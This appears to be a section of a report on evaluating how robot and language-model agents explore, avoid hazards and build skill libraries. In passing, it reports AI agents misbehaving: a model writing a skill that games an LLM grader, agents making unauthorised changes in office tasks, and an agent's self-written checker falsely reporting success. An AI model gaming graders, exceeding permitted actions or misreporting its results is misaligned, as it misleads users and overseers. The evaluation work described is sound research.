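In *BuilderBench*, Ghugare, Ji and colleagues (2025) criticise standard benchmarks for containing only a handful of similar test tasks. In their benchmark, a robot plays with cubes and is then tested on building structures it hasn't seen before. It receives only the target positions of the cubes' centres and has to work out the rest. The benchmark began with 42 structures and now has more than 50.

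One of the structures is a T, with one cube at the bottom and two side by side on top. If all three cubes face the same way, the top two fall off. The solution is to turn the bottom cube by about 45 degrees, because its diagonal is longer than its side and can support both.

The explore-first version has proved very hard for agents that learn from scratch. Ghugare and colleagues tested four methods on 12 of the simplest structures, counting a structure as complete if every cube was within 2 cm of its target. One method, MEGA, which practises reaching rarely visited states, completed both one-cube tasks and made some progress with two cubes, but performance with three cubes was negligible.

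The main experiments now use language-model agents, which see the target from the start and so don't explore freely first. They can build many of the easy structures, some with as many as nine cubes. On the hard ones, they get some of the blocks into place but fail to complete the structure. These results are for models available in March 2026, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may well do better.

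Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach, in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, describe how Claude Opus 4.6 tried to build the T. It had three attempts and could take notes between them. It recognised that a cube was sliding off, but guessed that the two upper cubes would hold each other in place, and never found the solution, which was to turn the bottom cube. The researchers think the main weakness of such agents is a reluctance to experiment.

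BuilderBench is a demanding test of whether an agent can invent ways to build things. Its designers included a few structures that they couldn't build themselves. They chose structures that need different skills, and they don't count placing a third separate block as a new skill for an agent that can already place two. A warehouse that stacks boxes all day, by contrast, needs an agent that can repeat the same skill many times.

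### What each kind of score says about relevance

A zero-shot score is the most direct measure of relevance for someone who wants a task done now. REAL comes close to zero-shot testing because the robot has only 50 seconds for each goal. However, the agent has to understand the request in the form the test uses. A robot that can put a can on a shelf but can't recognise the can in a picture of the goal will fail for a reason that has little to do with its movements.

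Few-shot scores reveal instrumental skills better than zero-shot scores do. In a zero-shot test, an arm that always drops the cube at the last moment scores zero, just like one that has never touched a cube. After ten attempts, the first arm may well succeed while the second still misses the cube. That difference is evidence that reaching and gripping were worth learning.

Fine-tuned scores show whether exploration reduces the training needed later. That matters to a manufacturer that trains each robot for a customer before delivery, but less to a family that expects a new robot to clear the table the same evening. The assessor should allow as much practice as the intended users would accept.

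Reporting more than one of these is often worthwhile, because an agent could do well on one and badly on another. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) separately tests how well a single pretrained agent explores a small grid world, how well it adapts with limited experience, and whether it is a good starting point for longer training. Rajeswar and colleagues let an agent learn about the reward during exploration so that it could plan for the task immediately. Its zero-shot performance was better than that of an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 steps, but it needed fine-tuning to do really well.

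Whatever the amount of practice, a comparison with an unexplored agent makes the score easier to interpret. One simple measure is

share of the gap closed = (E − N) / (T − N)

where E is the score with exploration, N is the score of the same agent without it, and T is the score of an agent trained fully on the task. Disagreement's 39.0% on URLB sounds like two fifths of the way to success. But DrQv2, the same kind of learner without exploration, already reached 17.7%, so exploration closed only 26% of the gap.

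### Drawing the test tasks from the intended uses

The two-phase design doesn't by itself measure relevance. REAL averages scores over goals that cover the table and the shelf, and URLB gives its 12 tasks equal weight. These averages favour broad competence over skill at the few things a particular user needs.

The choice of tasks can also change which method looks best. Eight of URLB's 12 tasks involve standing and moving around, including flips, which few people need a simulated walker to do. In experiments by Rajeswar and colleagues, methods that sought surprising or varied experience worked better for the two walking bodies, while skill-based methods and even random actions worked better for the arm. Someone training an arm could therefore choose the wrong kind of method by looking at the overall average.

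To turn the two-phase test into a relevance test, the assessor can draw the held-out tasks from the intended-use distribution:

1. Fix the intended uses and their weights before exploration begins.
2. Write several variants of each use, such as different fruit, crates and starting positions. Keep the test variants hidden from the agent and from the engineers who adjust it.
3. After exploration, test a saved copy of the agent on every use, with the amount of practice that users would allow.
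4. Average the results for each use and combine them with the weights, as in the expected-performance formula.
5. Repeat the test with a copy that hasn't explored.

Testing every use avoids missing one by chance. An alternative is to draw tasks at random in proportion to their weights and take a plain average, but a use with a weight of 0.05 would then have an 8% chance of being absent from a test of 50 tasks.

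REAL-ILD, with its ready-made push, illustrates the effect of the weights. If we again assume that it scores 0.47 on table goals and 0 on shelf goals, its weighted score is 0.42 for a user who wants 90% of the work done on the table and 0.05 for one who wants 90% done on the shelf. The published average of 0.234 is right only for a user who divides the work equally between the two.

The scoring rule should come from the intended uses too. Under REAL's rule, a robot that always leaves a jar 5 cm from its target scores 0.5. A robot that puts the jar exactly in place half the time and leaves it far away otherwise also scores about 0.5. If the jars have to fit into narrow slots, the first robot never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. The assessor should replace distance with the owner's criterion for a finished job.

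The agent may know its general purpose, as long as the specific test tasks stay hidden. For example, a kitchen robot could know that it will have to tidy up without knowing which objects to move or where they belong.

A test made up only of wanted tasks can miss harmful behaviour that the agent has also learned. Laskin and colleagues warn that agents that explore without human guidance may learn behaviour that conflicts with what people intend, and could damage themselves or their surroundings. A robot arm that packs every test crate correctly may also have learned to crush peaches, but it would get full marks unless one of the tasks gave it an opportunity to crush them.

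## Adding distractors and hazards so that wasted or unwanted learning shows

To detect wasted or harmful learning, an assessor can add distractors and hazards to the environment where the agent explores and is tested. A distractor is something that can occupy the agent but serves no intended use, such as a cube that nobody will ask for. A hazard is something the agent should avoid, such as a fragile crate or a forbidden part of the floor. The assessor scores both separately from the intended tasks. Skill with distractors is evidence of purposeless growth, and skills that regularly run into hazards are evidence of misdirected growth.

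### What a test without distractors hides

Suppose an owner needs an arm to handle a blue cube. The assessor lets three arms practise with only that cube on the table. New copies of the arms then practise for the same time with a green and a red cube there too. The competences are invented:

| Arm | Blue cube, alone | Blue cube, others present | Other cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
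| Second | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

With one cube on the table, all three arms look equally good, because they have nothing else to practise with. Adding more cubes hardly affects the first arm. The second divides its practice among all the cubes, so it does worse with the blue one. The third does as badly as the second with the blue cube but has learned almost nothing about the others, so they may be blocking its way or confusing its camera. This happens in real systems, and *Distracted Robot* (2025) cites a small study in which changing the surrounding objects cut robots' success by up to 50%. Only the last column distinguishes an arm that practises the wrong things from one that clutter hinders.

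In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) ran several exploration methods on matching tasks with and without a distractor. The distractor was a random signal that was added to what the agent saw and changed with the agent's actions. Researchers call this a noisy television, because a curious agent might keep changing the channel for ever. In a maze without the signal, APT, a method that seeks varied states, succeeded about twice as often as the researchers' own method, CIG, so that test alone would have favoured APT. With the signal, APT's success rate fell almost to zero, while CIG kept solving the maze throughout training. Like LEXA, CIG rewards disagreement between predictors, which fades with experience even for pure noise.

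Noise only wastes practice, but a distractor object such as a green cube can also add an unneeded skill to the agent's inventory. A thorough test therefore needs both kinds of distractor, and the assessor should check that they distract the agent. In a button puzzle, for example, the noisy signal had less effect than elsewhere, and one method explored more with it than without it. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

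### A spoken purpose and three cubes

The experiment by Cartoni and colleagues with red, green and blue cubes is a distractor test of this sort. They call their method purpose-directed open-ended learning. It turns a spoken request into a preference for certain objects:

1. The user says, for example, "Learn to manipulate blue objects", and speech-recognition software turns this into text.
2. An object detector lists what is on the table.
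3. A language model reads the request and the list, and picks out the relevant objects.
4. The arm starts with its gripper near one of these objects.
5. While exploring, the arm earns three equally weighted rewards. One is LEXA's usual reward for exploring. The second is 1 when the gripper is within 15 cm of a relevant object, and the third is 1 when such an object is at least 5 cm above its starting height.

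Some arms received a purpose about blue objects and others a purpose about green ones. The red cube was always a distractor. The blue and green cubes swapped roles, so each was relevant for some arms and a distractor for others. After training, the researchers tested the arms on 24 goals, each presented as a picture:

| Type of goal | Number | What the arm had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Posture | 6 | Bring its joints close to a target position |
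| Reaching | 2 | Reach the blue or the green cube |
| Pushing | 8 | Push the blue or green cube to within 15 cm of a target |
| Pick and place | 8 | Put the blue or green cube in the correct box |

None of these goals involves the red cube. The agent can spend practice time on it, but the test detects unneeded skill only with whichever of the other two cubes is not part of the purpose.

The researchers compared their arms with two kinds that had no purpose. One kind used LEXA alone, and the other used ALAN*, their reconstruction of a later system that starts the gripper near objects and rewards the arm for changing the scene. They trained nine arms for LEXA and three for each of the other conditions.

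The arms with a purpose did much better at reaching, pushing and placing the cube specified in that purpose. They learned to pick up and place that cube, which the LEXA and ALAN* arms had not begun to learn. They did somewhat worse than the unfocused arms with the other cube, and about the same on posture. The improvement in pushing and placing is encouraging because the extra rewards were only for approaching and lifting.

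It is harder to say how much the arms gave up for this gain, because the paper shows the gain and the loss in a graph without exact figures, and three runs are few for estimating a small loss. The gain may also not come from the purpose alone, since the arms earn rewards for approaching and lifting that LEXA and ALAN* lack, and those rewards might help with any cube. It would be useful to add an arm that earns them for all three cubes. If it learned to place the blue cube just as well, the extra rewards would explain the gain better than the focus on blue.

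### Robots that are safe because they hardly move

Hazard tests have revealed some strange skills. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated two-legged "cheetah" with METRA, which rewards skills for going far apart. The cheetah covered a lot of ground, but when it learned from camera images, it flipped over in more than 70% of test episodes, which could damage a real robot.

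The paper's own method uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description. During training, CLIP compares images of the robot with "flips over" and "stands normally". If "flips over" fits better, the robot gets no reward for what it is doing. Across three training runs, this method produced the fewest flips of any that learned to move well. With DoDont, which learns from demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, the robot still flipped in more than 35% of episodes, and in 50% when the demonstrations were labelled automatically. METRA, both versions of DoDont and the CLIP-guided method had similar state coverage, so they would have scored about equally on a measure of breadth alone.

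Three other methods also rarely flipped, but they had barely learned to move. Hussonnois and colleagues encountered the same problem in their 2025 work on human-aligned skill discovery, which adds a reward learned from preferences. They built a square room with four hazardous areas and tried five simulated robots, from a simple point to a four-legged "ant". A formula stood in for the human labeller:

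reward = distance from the start − 100 if in a hazard − 10 if passing through a wall

They plotted each set of skills by its coverage of the room and its average score on this formula. With the point robot and a racing car, the unguided method LSD covered much of the room but scored badly, while preference-trained skills balanced coverage and score better. With an ordinary car and two four-legged robots, LSD's safety costs were low only because it had failed to learn to move around the room. A second room contained a box, and the formula favoured pushing it far. The preference-trained robots moved the box to more places than LSD's did, with every body.

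Skills that reach few goals can also be unsafe. In the researchers' round room, skills from DIAYN (the method in *Diversity is All You Need*) reached only 24% of the goals but had an average safety cost of 23.9, about twice LSD's.

Yang and colleagues combine ability and harm in one number, safe state coverage, which is the number of safe squares a robot visits minus the number of hazardous ones. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, use the same measure but also report the share of visited squares that were safe. Their method, COLLIE, learns from a few dozen segments of movement labelled good, neutral or bad. In one task, an ant-shaped robot had to avoid a hole. The first two columns below are averages over five runs, and the last two are rough estimates calculated from them:

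| Method | Safe minus hazardous squares | Share safe | Safe squares | Hazardous squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | 4 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| METRA | 1,179 | 74.7% | 1,780 | 600 |
| COLLIE | 1,149 | 90.6% | 1,280 | 130 |

METRA ranks first on the combined number even though it entered more than four times as many hazardous squares as COLLIE. Its lead of 30 is much smaller than the variation between runs, and the lead depends on treating a visit to the hole as no worse than missing a safe square. If hazardous squares count double, COLLIE leads by about 1,020 to 580. The share of visited squares that are safe is also misleading, because it ranks DIAYN first for visiting four squares. An assessor should report safe and hazardous squares separately and let the owner decide how bad a visit to the hole is.

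### Measuring side effects

Not all harm happens in a forbidden area. An arm may do what its owner wants and knock over a cup of coffee on the way. *Focused Skill Discovery* measures such side effects for skills that each have a target, such as moving one object. It describes the world as a list of variables and defines

side effects = expected number of non-target variables that differ between the start and end of the skill

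For example, if a skill for moving apples knocks over a crate 30% of the time and bruises a peach 50% of the time, it has 0.8 side effects on average. The learning method penalises skills for these side effects. The agent's own position is one of the variables, so in some skills the agent collects an object and then walks back to where it started.

The paper compares this method with an earlier one, DUSDi, which is designed to make the non-target variables carry no information about which skill is running. But if every skill knocks over the coffee, the spill doesn't reveal which skill is running, so DUSDi's objective doesn't discourage it.

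The experiments used three small grid worlds, with 16 skills per agent and 50 training runs for the later tasks. The first world has four rooms with tools to collect and no hazards. Penalising side effects there made three existing methods explore 5.3, 2.7 and 3.0 times as efficiently, but DUSDi explored about as well. The difference appeared in the other two worlds. In one, the agent has to gather resources without trampling three plants. In the other, it has to collect treasure from behind a patch of mud without tracking mud over too many squares, which only agents with the new method's skills could do.

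In the most informative experiment, the researchers rewarded the agents only for gathering the resources but scored them on the full task, which included leaving the plants unharmed. Agents with the new skills avoided trampling the plants anyway, while the others trampled them as they gathered. This test is realistic because people who ask for something rarely list everything that should stay as it is.

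The measure is fairly crude. It counts a trampled plant and a moved chair equally unless the assessor adds weights. It also compares only the start and end of a skill, so it counts no side effects when an arm swings through the space where somebody's head might be and then returns.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to language-model agents. Its 201 tasks involve emails, calendars and support tickets, and each contains a trap. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and a related internal ticket is within reach. Replying is permitted, but commenting on the ticket is not. A program replays every change the agent made, checks whether the user's goal was met, and separately compares the changes with a list of permitted ones. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 look equally good until the second check:

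| Share of tasks | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| At least one unauthorised change | 7.5% | 23.9% |
| Goal met with no unauthorised change | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Across all 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also made an unauthorised change. This figure includes 45 tasks in which the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. The program counts the goal as met in these tasks whatever the agent does. In the other 156 tasks, the figure is 4.1%.

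### Choosing the distractors

If an agent divides its practice equally among the objects it finds, and one of them is relevant, that object gets

1 / (1 + number of distractors)

of the practice. With two distractors, as on Cartoni's table, the share is a third, and with eight it is a ninth. Adding distractors therefore makes a scattered learner easier to detect, but too many make the table unlike the place where the arm will work. A sensible plan is to train some arms with no distractors, some with about as many as the workplace contains, and some with several times that number. The success of a focused arm should stay roughly level from one group to the next.

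The distractors should also differ in kind from the objects the agent is meant to use. An arm that learns to grip a red cube has learned most of what it needs to grip a blue one, so distractors that differ only in colour make scattered practice look less wasteful than it is. A ball or a soft bag would be a stricter test. Close lookalikes are still useful for checking whether the agent can tell what is relevant. For sensor signals, *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) uses three kinds of distractor: some vary by themselves, some copy the statistics of real signals, and some rise and fall as a typical reward would.

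Swapping the roles of the objects prevents an easy object from passing for a well-chosen one. Suppose the blue cube happens to be nearer the arm, and an assessor gets these made-up success rates:

| Purpose | Blue cube | Green cube |
|---|---|---|
| Blue objects | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Green objects | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |

An assessor who tried only the blue purpose would find a gap in success of 0.60 between the named cube and the other one. With only the green purpose, the gap would be 0.30. Comparing each cube with its own baseline is fairer. Naming a cube raises success with it by 0.35 for blue and 0.25 for green, an average of 0.30. Naming the other cube lowers success by 0.15 in both cases.

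Reporting the gain and the loss together also helps the owner decide whether to focus the agent's learning. With these numbers, focusing is worthwhile if the named cube accounts for more than a third of the work on the two cubes. An owner whose requests are evenly split would benefit, but one who almost always needs the other cube would not.

### Placing and counting the hazards

Hazards should be near where the agent has to work. In the office tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 22% of runs when the item they needed belonged to a larger structure, such as a series of meetings, and in 9% when it stood alone. If a peach is at the far end of the shed, the arm may never go there, so the evaluator learns little about how it treats peaches.

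The assessor should therefore report how many chances the agent had to do harm, as well as how often it did. If an arm crushes no peaches in 100 independent attempts, its true rate of crushing them could still be about 3%, which may be far too high for a serious hazard.

The most useful single figure is often the share of attempts in which the agent finished the task and did no harm, as in the last row of the table for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. The assessor can't calculate it from the success rate and the harm rate alone, because the harm may have happened mostly in failed attempts or in successful ones, so someone has to record both results for every attempt.

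### Weaknesses of hazard tests

A hazard test measures only the harms that somebody thought of. Hussonnois and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that learn under safety rules fixed in advance, and prefer to have a person watch the training and react to surprises. In their later work on semantic labels, a labeller can name kinds of behaviour, and so could add a new hazard on seeing it. But the scores in their own rooms still count only the hazards they put there. Finding unwanted skills that nobody listed requires continued monitoring.

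The signal that guides the agent and the score used to evaluate it may also share a mistake. In the hazard rooms, one formula both produced the simulated preferences and measured how well the robots followed them. If the formula had left out a hazard, the robots would have learned to ignore it and still scored well. Luan and colleagues likewise generated their labels from the rules of each task. They tried random labels near the edges of the hazards and found that COLLIE still performed fairly well, but a consistent mistake could do more damage.

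DoDont's failure with the cheetah is a good argument for scoring skills separately from the signal that guides learning. DoDont guided the robot with a classifier trained to more than 97% accuracy on the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues found that the classifier had learned to recognise the colour of the ground, not the robot's posture, so it classed flips it hadn't seen before as desirable. They discovered this because they counted flips separately. If they had also used the classifier to score the robot, its skills would have looked fine.

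People can provide an independent check when the behaviour is hard to define. Yang and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to look "twisted" and showed ten people pairs of videos, one from their method and one from METRA. The participants judged the video from Yang's method more twisted 90% of the time. A check like this is easy enough to repeat for most hazards that a person can see.

Guidance against a hazard can also stop an agent from learning much else. When Yang and colleagues gave a four-legged robot no reward for flipped positions, it flipped less than 20% of the time but stayed near its starting point. When they gave it a tenth of the usual reward, it stopped flipping altogether and explored much more. They also asked the cheetah to avoid both flipping and the right-hand side of its track, but it learned only to avoid flipping. Most owners want a robot to avoid more than two things,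 so testing one hazard at a time will probably overstate how well guidance works.

All the robot-learning experiments in this section were simulated, and those on side effects used grid worlds with a complete list of variables. No such list exists for a real shed, and it would be dangerous to let an arm practise near people to see whether it hits them. An assessor can use stand-ins, such as a padded dummy with a pressure sensor or a tray of overripe peaches. The arm may treat a dummy differently from a person, but the test would include the weight, friction and camera errors that simulations tend to get wrong.

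## Auditing the skill libraries that language-model agents write

Many language-model agents keep each skill in its own file, and together these files form the agent's skill library. An auditor can read the files, count them, and delete one to find out what changes. A robot arm's skills, by contrast, usually share one neural network, so an assessor has to run the arm to find out what it can do. A skill library doesn't include everything the agent can do, because the language model already had many abilities before it wrote any of the files.

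The audit has five steps:

1. Count the skills.
2. Log which ones the agent uses in later tasks.
3. Measure lift, the change in task success when a skill is available, by running the same tasks with and without it.
4. Merge duplicates.
5. Compare what remains with the intended tasks.

### How an agent writes, finds and revises a skill

Many later systems follow the design of Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Voyager as keeping a growing library of short programs. The same language model wrote the programs, checked whether they worked, and revised them based on what happened in the game.

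In 2026, a skill is more often a folder. Its main file begins with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also hold scripts, reference data and tests. At the start of a task, the agent gets a list of skill names and descriptions. If a skill looks relevant, the agent opens its main file, follows the instructions and runs any scripts. Lin and colleagues' agent can write a new skill when none fits. If the new skill comes with tests, it must pass them before being added to the library.

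In *ContinualSkillBench*, the agent also revises its library after every task, creating or changing a skill based on feedback from an automatic grader. Guan and colleagues print some of these skills. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote one for reading financial tables, with reminders to check whether a figure is in thousands or millions and whether the question is about one line or a total. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one for answering medical questions. Alongside vaccination schedules, it includes a warning that the grader may be a language model with a list of criteria, so the answer should cover several of them. That advice is more useful for scoring well on the test than for helping a patient, and an auditor would find it only by reading the file.

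Revising a skill can also do harm. Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLENS*, interviewed five people who maintain skills and found that fixing one case may break others that used to work. The auditor should therefore treat each revised skill as new and repeat the old tests.

### Counting skills and logging their use

The number of skills in an agent's library is easy to count but reveals little about their relevance. Over 500 tasks in *ContinualSkillBench*, GPT-4o stored 384 skills and the stronger GPT-5.3-Codex stored 205, but GPT-4o used its skills less. Guan and colleagues think GPT-4o was saving fragments of individual tasks instead of combining them into general procedures.

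The next step is to log what the agent does with each file. The reuse rate, the share of stored skills that the agent uses again in later tasks, can be low even for capable agents. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote control programs for robots, mostly in simulation. An agent could save useful code and notes after each task and inherit them in the next. *SEAR* calls a series of tasks with one inherited library a lineage. The final programs imported only 16 to 21% of their lineage's skill modules, and the top tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68% of all uses.

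The other four fifths were not necessarily irrelevant. Each lineage contained 96 to 133 skills that newer versions had replaced, and agents tend to stop using the old version of a useful skill. Agents can also learn from a file without importing it. DeepSeek-v4-flash imported library code in only 34% of its programs for one group of household tasks, yet access to a library raised its success rate on those tasks by 18 percentage points, more than for any other model. Wang and colleagues conclude that this model mostly uses its library by reading it. An audit log should therefore record when the agent opens a file as well as when it runs the code.

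#### Useful skills that the agent doesn't open

An agent may also overlook a skill that would have helped. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, studied this with 84 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that pairs practical computer tasks with skills written by people. They also collected 34,198 skills from public repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each task three times under increasingly realistic conditions:

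| Skills available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The paired skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% |
| The paired skills, with the agent free to choose | 51.2% |
| The paired skills among distracting ones | 43.5% |
| Five skills the agent finds in the whole collection, paired skills included | 40.1% |
| Five skills the agent finds after the paired ones are taken out | 38.4% |
| None | 35.4% |

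The paired skills were the same in the first three rows. When the agent was free to choose, it loaded all of them in only 49% of attempts, and this fell to 31% when distracting skills were present. In the remaining attempts, helpful skills would appear as unused in a log. In the last search condition, where no skill had been chosen for the task, two other models scored 2.0 and 0.8 points lower than with no skills.

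Adding skills to a library without a purpose can do harm, because the right skill is harder to find in a large library. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scores each agent's choice of skills by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when the agent picks exactly the skills the task needs. Zhu and colleagues added unneeded skills to the library until the score had fallen by 0.10 and did not recover. That took about 27 extra skills for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 56 for GPT-5.5 and 195 for Claude Opus 4.7.

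Success rates can hide such mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues mixed five distracting skills in with the right ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate dropped only from 72% to 70%, but its selection score fell from 98% to 78%. Some agents presumably chose a wrong skill and recovered by trial and error. *SkillCoach* therefore scores separately from success whether the agent chose the right skills, followed their steps, combined them in the right order and made the final checks.

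#### Frequent use without benefit

An agent may also reuse a skill often even though it is worthless. In one of the robotics runs, Claude Opus 5 practised without a grader and wrote its own program for checking whether an object was in place. Judged by reuse alone, this checker would have looked like one of the best skills in the library. The agent had calibrated it on 16 attempts, and in the three that failed, the object hadn't moved at all. The checker then reported success 699 times and was wrong in 91% of those cases. Because the robot stopped whenever the checker reported success, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the checker's result as a fact, which carried over to later sessions. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

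### Measuring lift

Lift is a better guide, because it measures what a skill changes:

lift = success rate with the skill − success rate without it

Suppose an assistant at a small accounting firm has three intended uses: monthly expense reports, with a weight of 0.70, client emails, with 0.25, and annual tax returns, with 0.05. An auditor can multiply a skill's lift on each task by the task's weight and add up the results. With invented numbers:

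| Skill | Uses in a year | Lift on reports | Lift on emails | Lift on returns | Weighted lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a polite greeting | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Put dates in one format | 240 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.215 |
| Check the totals on a tax return | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.030 |
| Find palindromes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The greeting skill is the most used but adds nothing, because the language model writes polite greetings without it. The tax skill runs only three times a year but makes a large difference each time. If the firm instead weights its tasks by the cost of mistakes, say at 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50, the tax skill ranks first, with a weighted lift of 0.30 compared with 0.17 for the date skill.

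#### What to compare the skill with

The comparison without the skill has to be a fair one. Agents in *ContinualSkillBench* did better when they worked through tasks in sequence than when they started each one afresh, and it would be natural to credit the skill library. But these agents also remembered earlier tasks and feedback. Guan and colleagues therefore ran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 through the law, finance and healthcare tasks again with the same memory but no library to maintain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were:

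| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Each task by itself | 0.469 |
| In sequence, memory only | 0.585 |
| In sequence, memory and a skill library | 0.582 |

On average, then, the library added nothing to what the agents gained from memory, but its effect depended on the kind of task. On tasks with one exact answer, the library helped in five of six comparisons and made no difference in the sixth. On open-ended tasks, agents with a library did worse in five of six comparisons, perhaps because they stuck too closely to earlier solutions.

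A second control accounts for the effect of giving the agent more to read. *SkillCenter* (2026) adds a placebo condition in which the agent gets three irrelevant skills of about the same length as the real ones. The difference in results between the real skills and the placebo is then due to the skills' content.

#### Two meanings of zero lift

When lift is zero, the auditor should look at the two success rates behind it. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time with and without the skill, the model can already do the task and the skill is redundant. If it succeeds 5% of the time either way, the skill doesn't help. *Beyond Gain* (2026) proves that a measure that is always zero when the two rates are equal cannot tell these cases apart. Deleting the skill may be right in both cases, but in the second the agent still needs a skill that works. These findings apply only to the model tested, since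 a weaker model might still need the redundant skill.

The robotics experiments suggest that lift is easiest to find on tasks where the model sometimes succeeds without the library. Wang and colleagues compared success with and without an inherited library for 25 combinations of model and task family. The library added 12.0 points on average where the model succeeded 30 to 80% of the time without it. Above 80% it added 0.9 points, because there was little left to gain. Below 30% it added 3.0, partly because the weak models rarely reused what they had saved. An auditor who tests a library only on very easy or very hard tasks could easily conclude that it is useless.

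An agent's performance also depends on which model wrote its skill library. On RoboLab, a set of 105 cluttered tabletop tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 46.9% of the time with no library, 42.4% with a library it had written itself, and 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.6-sol could evidently use stored skills well but had not written good ones.

#### How many runs a measurement takes

Agents don't behave the same way every time, so lift is hard to measure precisely. If the true success rates are 80% with a skill and 60% without it, and the auditor does 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

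√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 20 ) = 0.14

A real lift of 0.20 could easily go undetected with that much noise. With 200 runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.045, but testing 100 skills this way would take 40,000 runs. To make the work manageable, the auditor can use the usage log to start with tasks in which the agent opened the skill, since deleting it can have little effect on the others. The auditor can also remove skills in groups and look more closely only at groups whose removal changes something, though this can miss a harmful skill that shares a group with a helpful one.

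### Removing a skill to find out whether it is instrumental

Removing the skill that puts dates in one format lowers the agent's success on expense reports by 30 percentage points, which shows that the skill is instrumental. Nobody at the accounting firm asks for this formatting, so an auditor who compared the library with a list of requests might call the skill purposeless.

*SkillBrew* (2026) tests a skill by rerunning the same task without it, keeping everything else unchanged. It sorts the cases where the outcome changes by whether the skill turned failure into success or success into failure. A language model reads both groups and decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove the skill. Removal is permanent in that system. An auditor would do better to archive doubtful skills, since a skill for annual tax returns may show no benefit in tests done in June.

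Some skills in the robotics libraries are probably instrumental. In one task a bowl was wider than the robot's gripper, so the agent wrote a skill for pinching the rim. Later programs imported it 66 times, though few users will ask a robot to pinch a rim. The skills that agents carried from one simulator to another were also of this kind, mostly routines for moving the arm and closing the gripper. Programs that imported these skills had success rates 17 to 36 percentage points higher than programs that did not.

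Wang and colleagues call that difference lift. It is weaker evidence than a removal test because the agent chooses when to import a skill. It may, for example, import a gripping routine mostly on tasks that are already easy. Ruling this out requires deleting the routine and running the same tasks again.

A removal test can also go wrong in several ways:

- **Notes.** The lesson may survive elsewhere. Between 83 and 93% of Claude Opus 5's programs contained names that came from inherited notes, so an auditor who deletes only the code may leave much of the skill in place.
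- **Rewriting.** An agent that notices the gap may write the skill again during the test. The auditor should freeze the library first.
- **Dependencies.** If the expense-report skill runs the date skill's script, deleting the script breaks both. The date skill is then clearly instrumental, but part of the measured loss could come from an error message that a small edit would fix.
- **Duplicates.** Suppose the library has two date skills and the firm's reports succeed 80% of the time. Removing either one changes nothing, because the agent uses the other. Removing both lowers success to 50%. An auditor who tested them one at a time and then deleted everything with zero lift would lose the ability altogether.

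### Crediting a change by its effect on later tasks

An agent can also run a test like this before it saves a skill. Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLMASTER*, trained a small language model to manage its own library in this way. After each task, the model proposes a new skill, revises an old one or leaves the library alone. If it makes a change, the system picks four related tasks, called probes, and runs each with the old library and with the new one. The score for a run is

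score = 0 if the agent fails, or 1 + (M − steps) / M if it succeeds

where M is the maximum number of steps allowed. A skill can therefore earn credit by making a task possible or by making it quicker. The value of the change is

value = average change in score + 0.3 × (probes improved − probes worsened) / 4

and during training the system keeps only changes with a value above zero. For example, with M = 50 and invented results:

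| Probe | Old library | New library | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success in 20 steps (1.60) | Success in 14 steps (1.72) | +0.12 |
| 2 | Success in 30 steps (1.40) | Success in 35 steps (1.30) | −0.10 |
| 3 | Failure (0) | Success in 25 steps (1.50) | +1.50 |
| 4 | Failure (0) | Failure (0) | 0 |

The average change is 0.38. Two probes improved and one got worse, which adds 0.075, so the value is 0.455 and the system keeps the skill.

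In one case from ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, an existing skill included an instruction to put food in the microwave before heating it, but heating works only while the agent is holding the food. The agent noticed this and corrected the skill. On a probe after that, it spent two steps at the microwave, down from eight.

The trained agent succeeded on 98.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 89.9% for the best earlier method, in which a separate teacher model writes the skills. In a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 72.7% to 82.0%. When Yang and colleagues removed the probe-based reward, performance dropped on both benchmarks, which is fairly good evidence that judging skills by later tasks helps.

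The result of a relevance audit depends heavily on which tasks serve as probes. In ALFWorld, the probes come from the same family as the task the agent has just done, so a skill learned while heating food is credited for helping with other heating tasks. This works well if the owner wants the agent to heat food. But an agent that spent its time on palindromes would be probed on palindromes too, and would get credit for improving at them even if its owner had no use for them. Drawing the probes from the intended-use distribution would fix this, and would also detect changes that help with one intended task but harm another.

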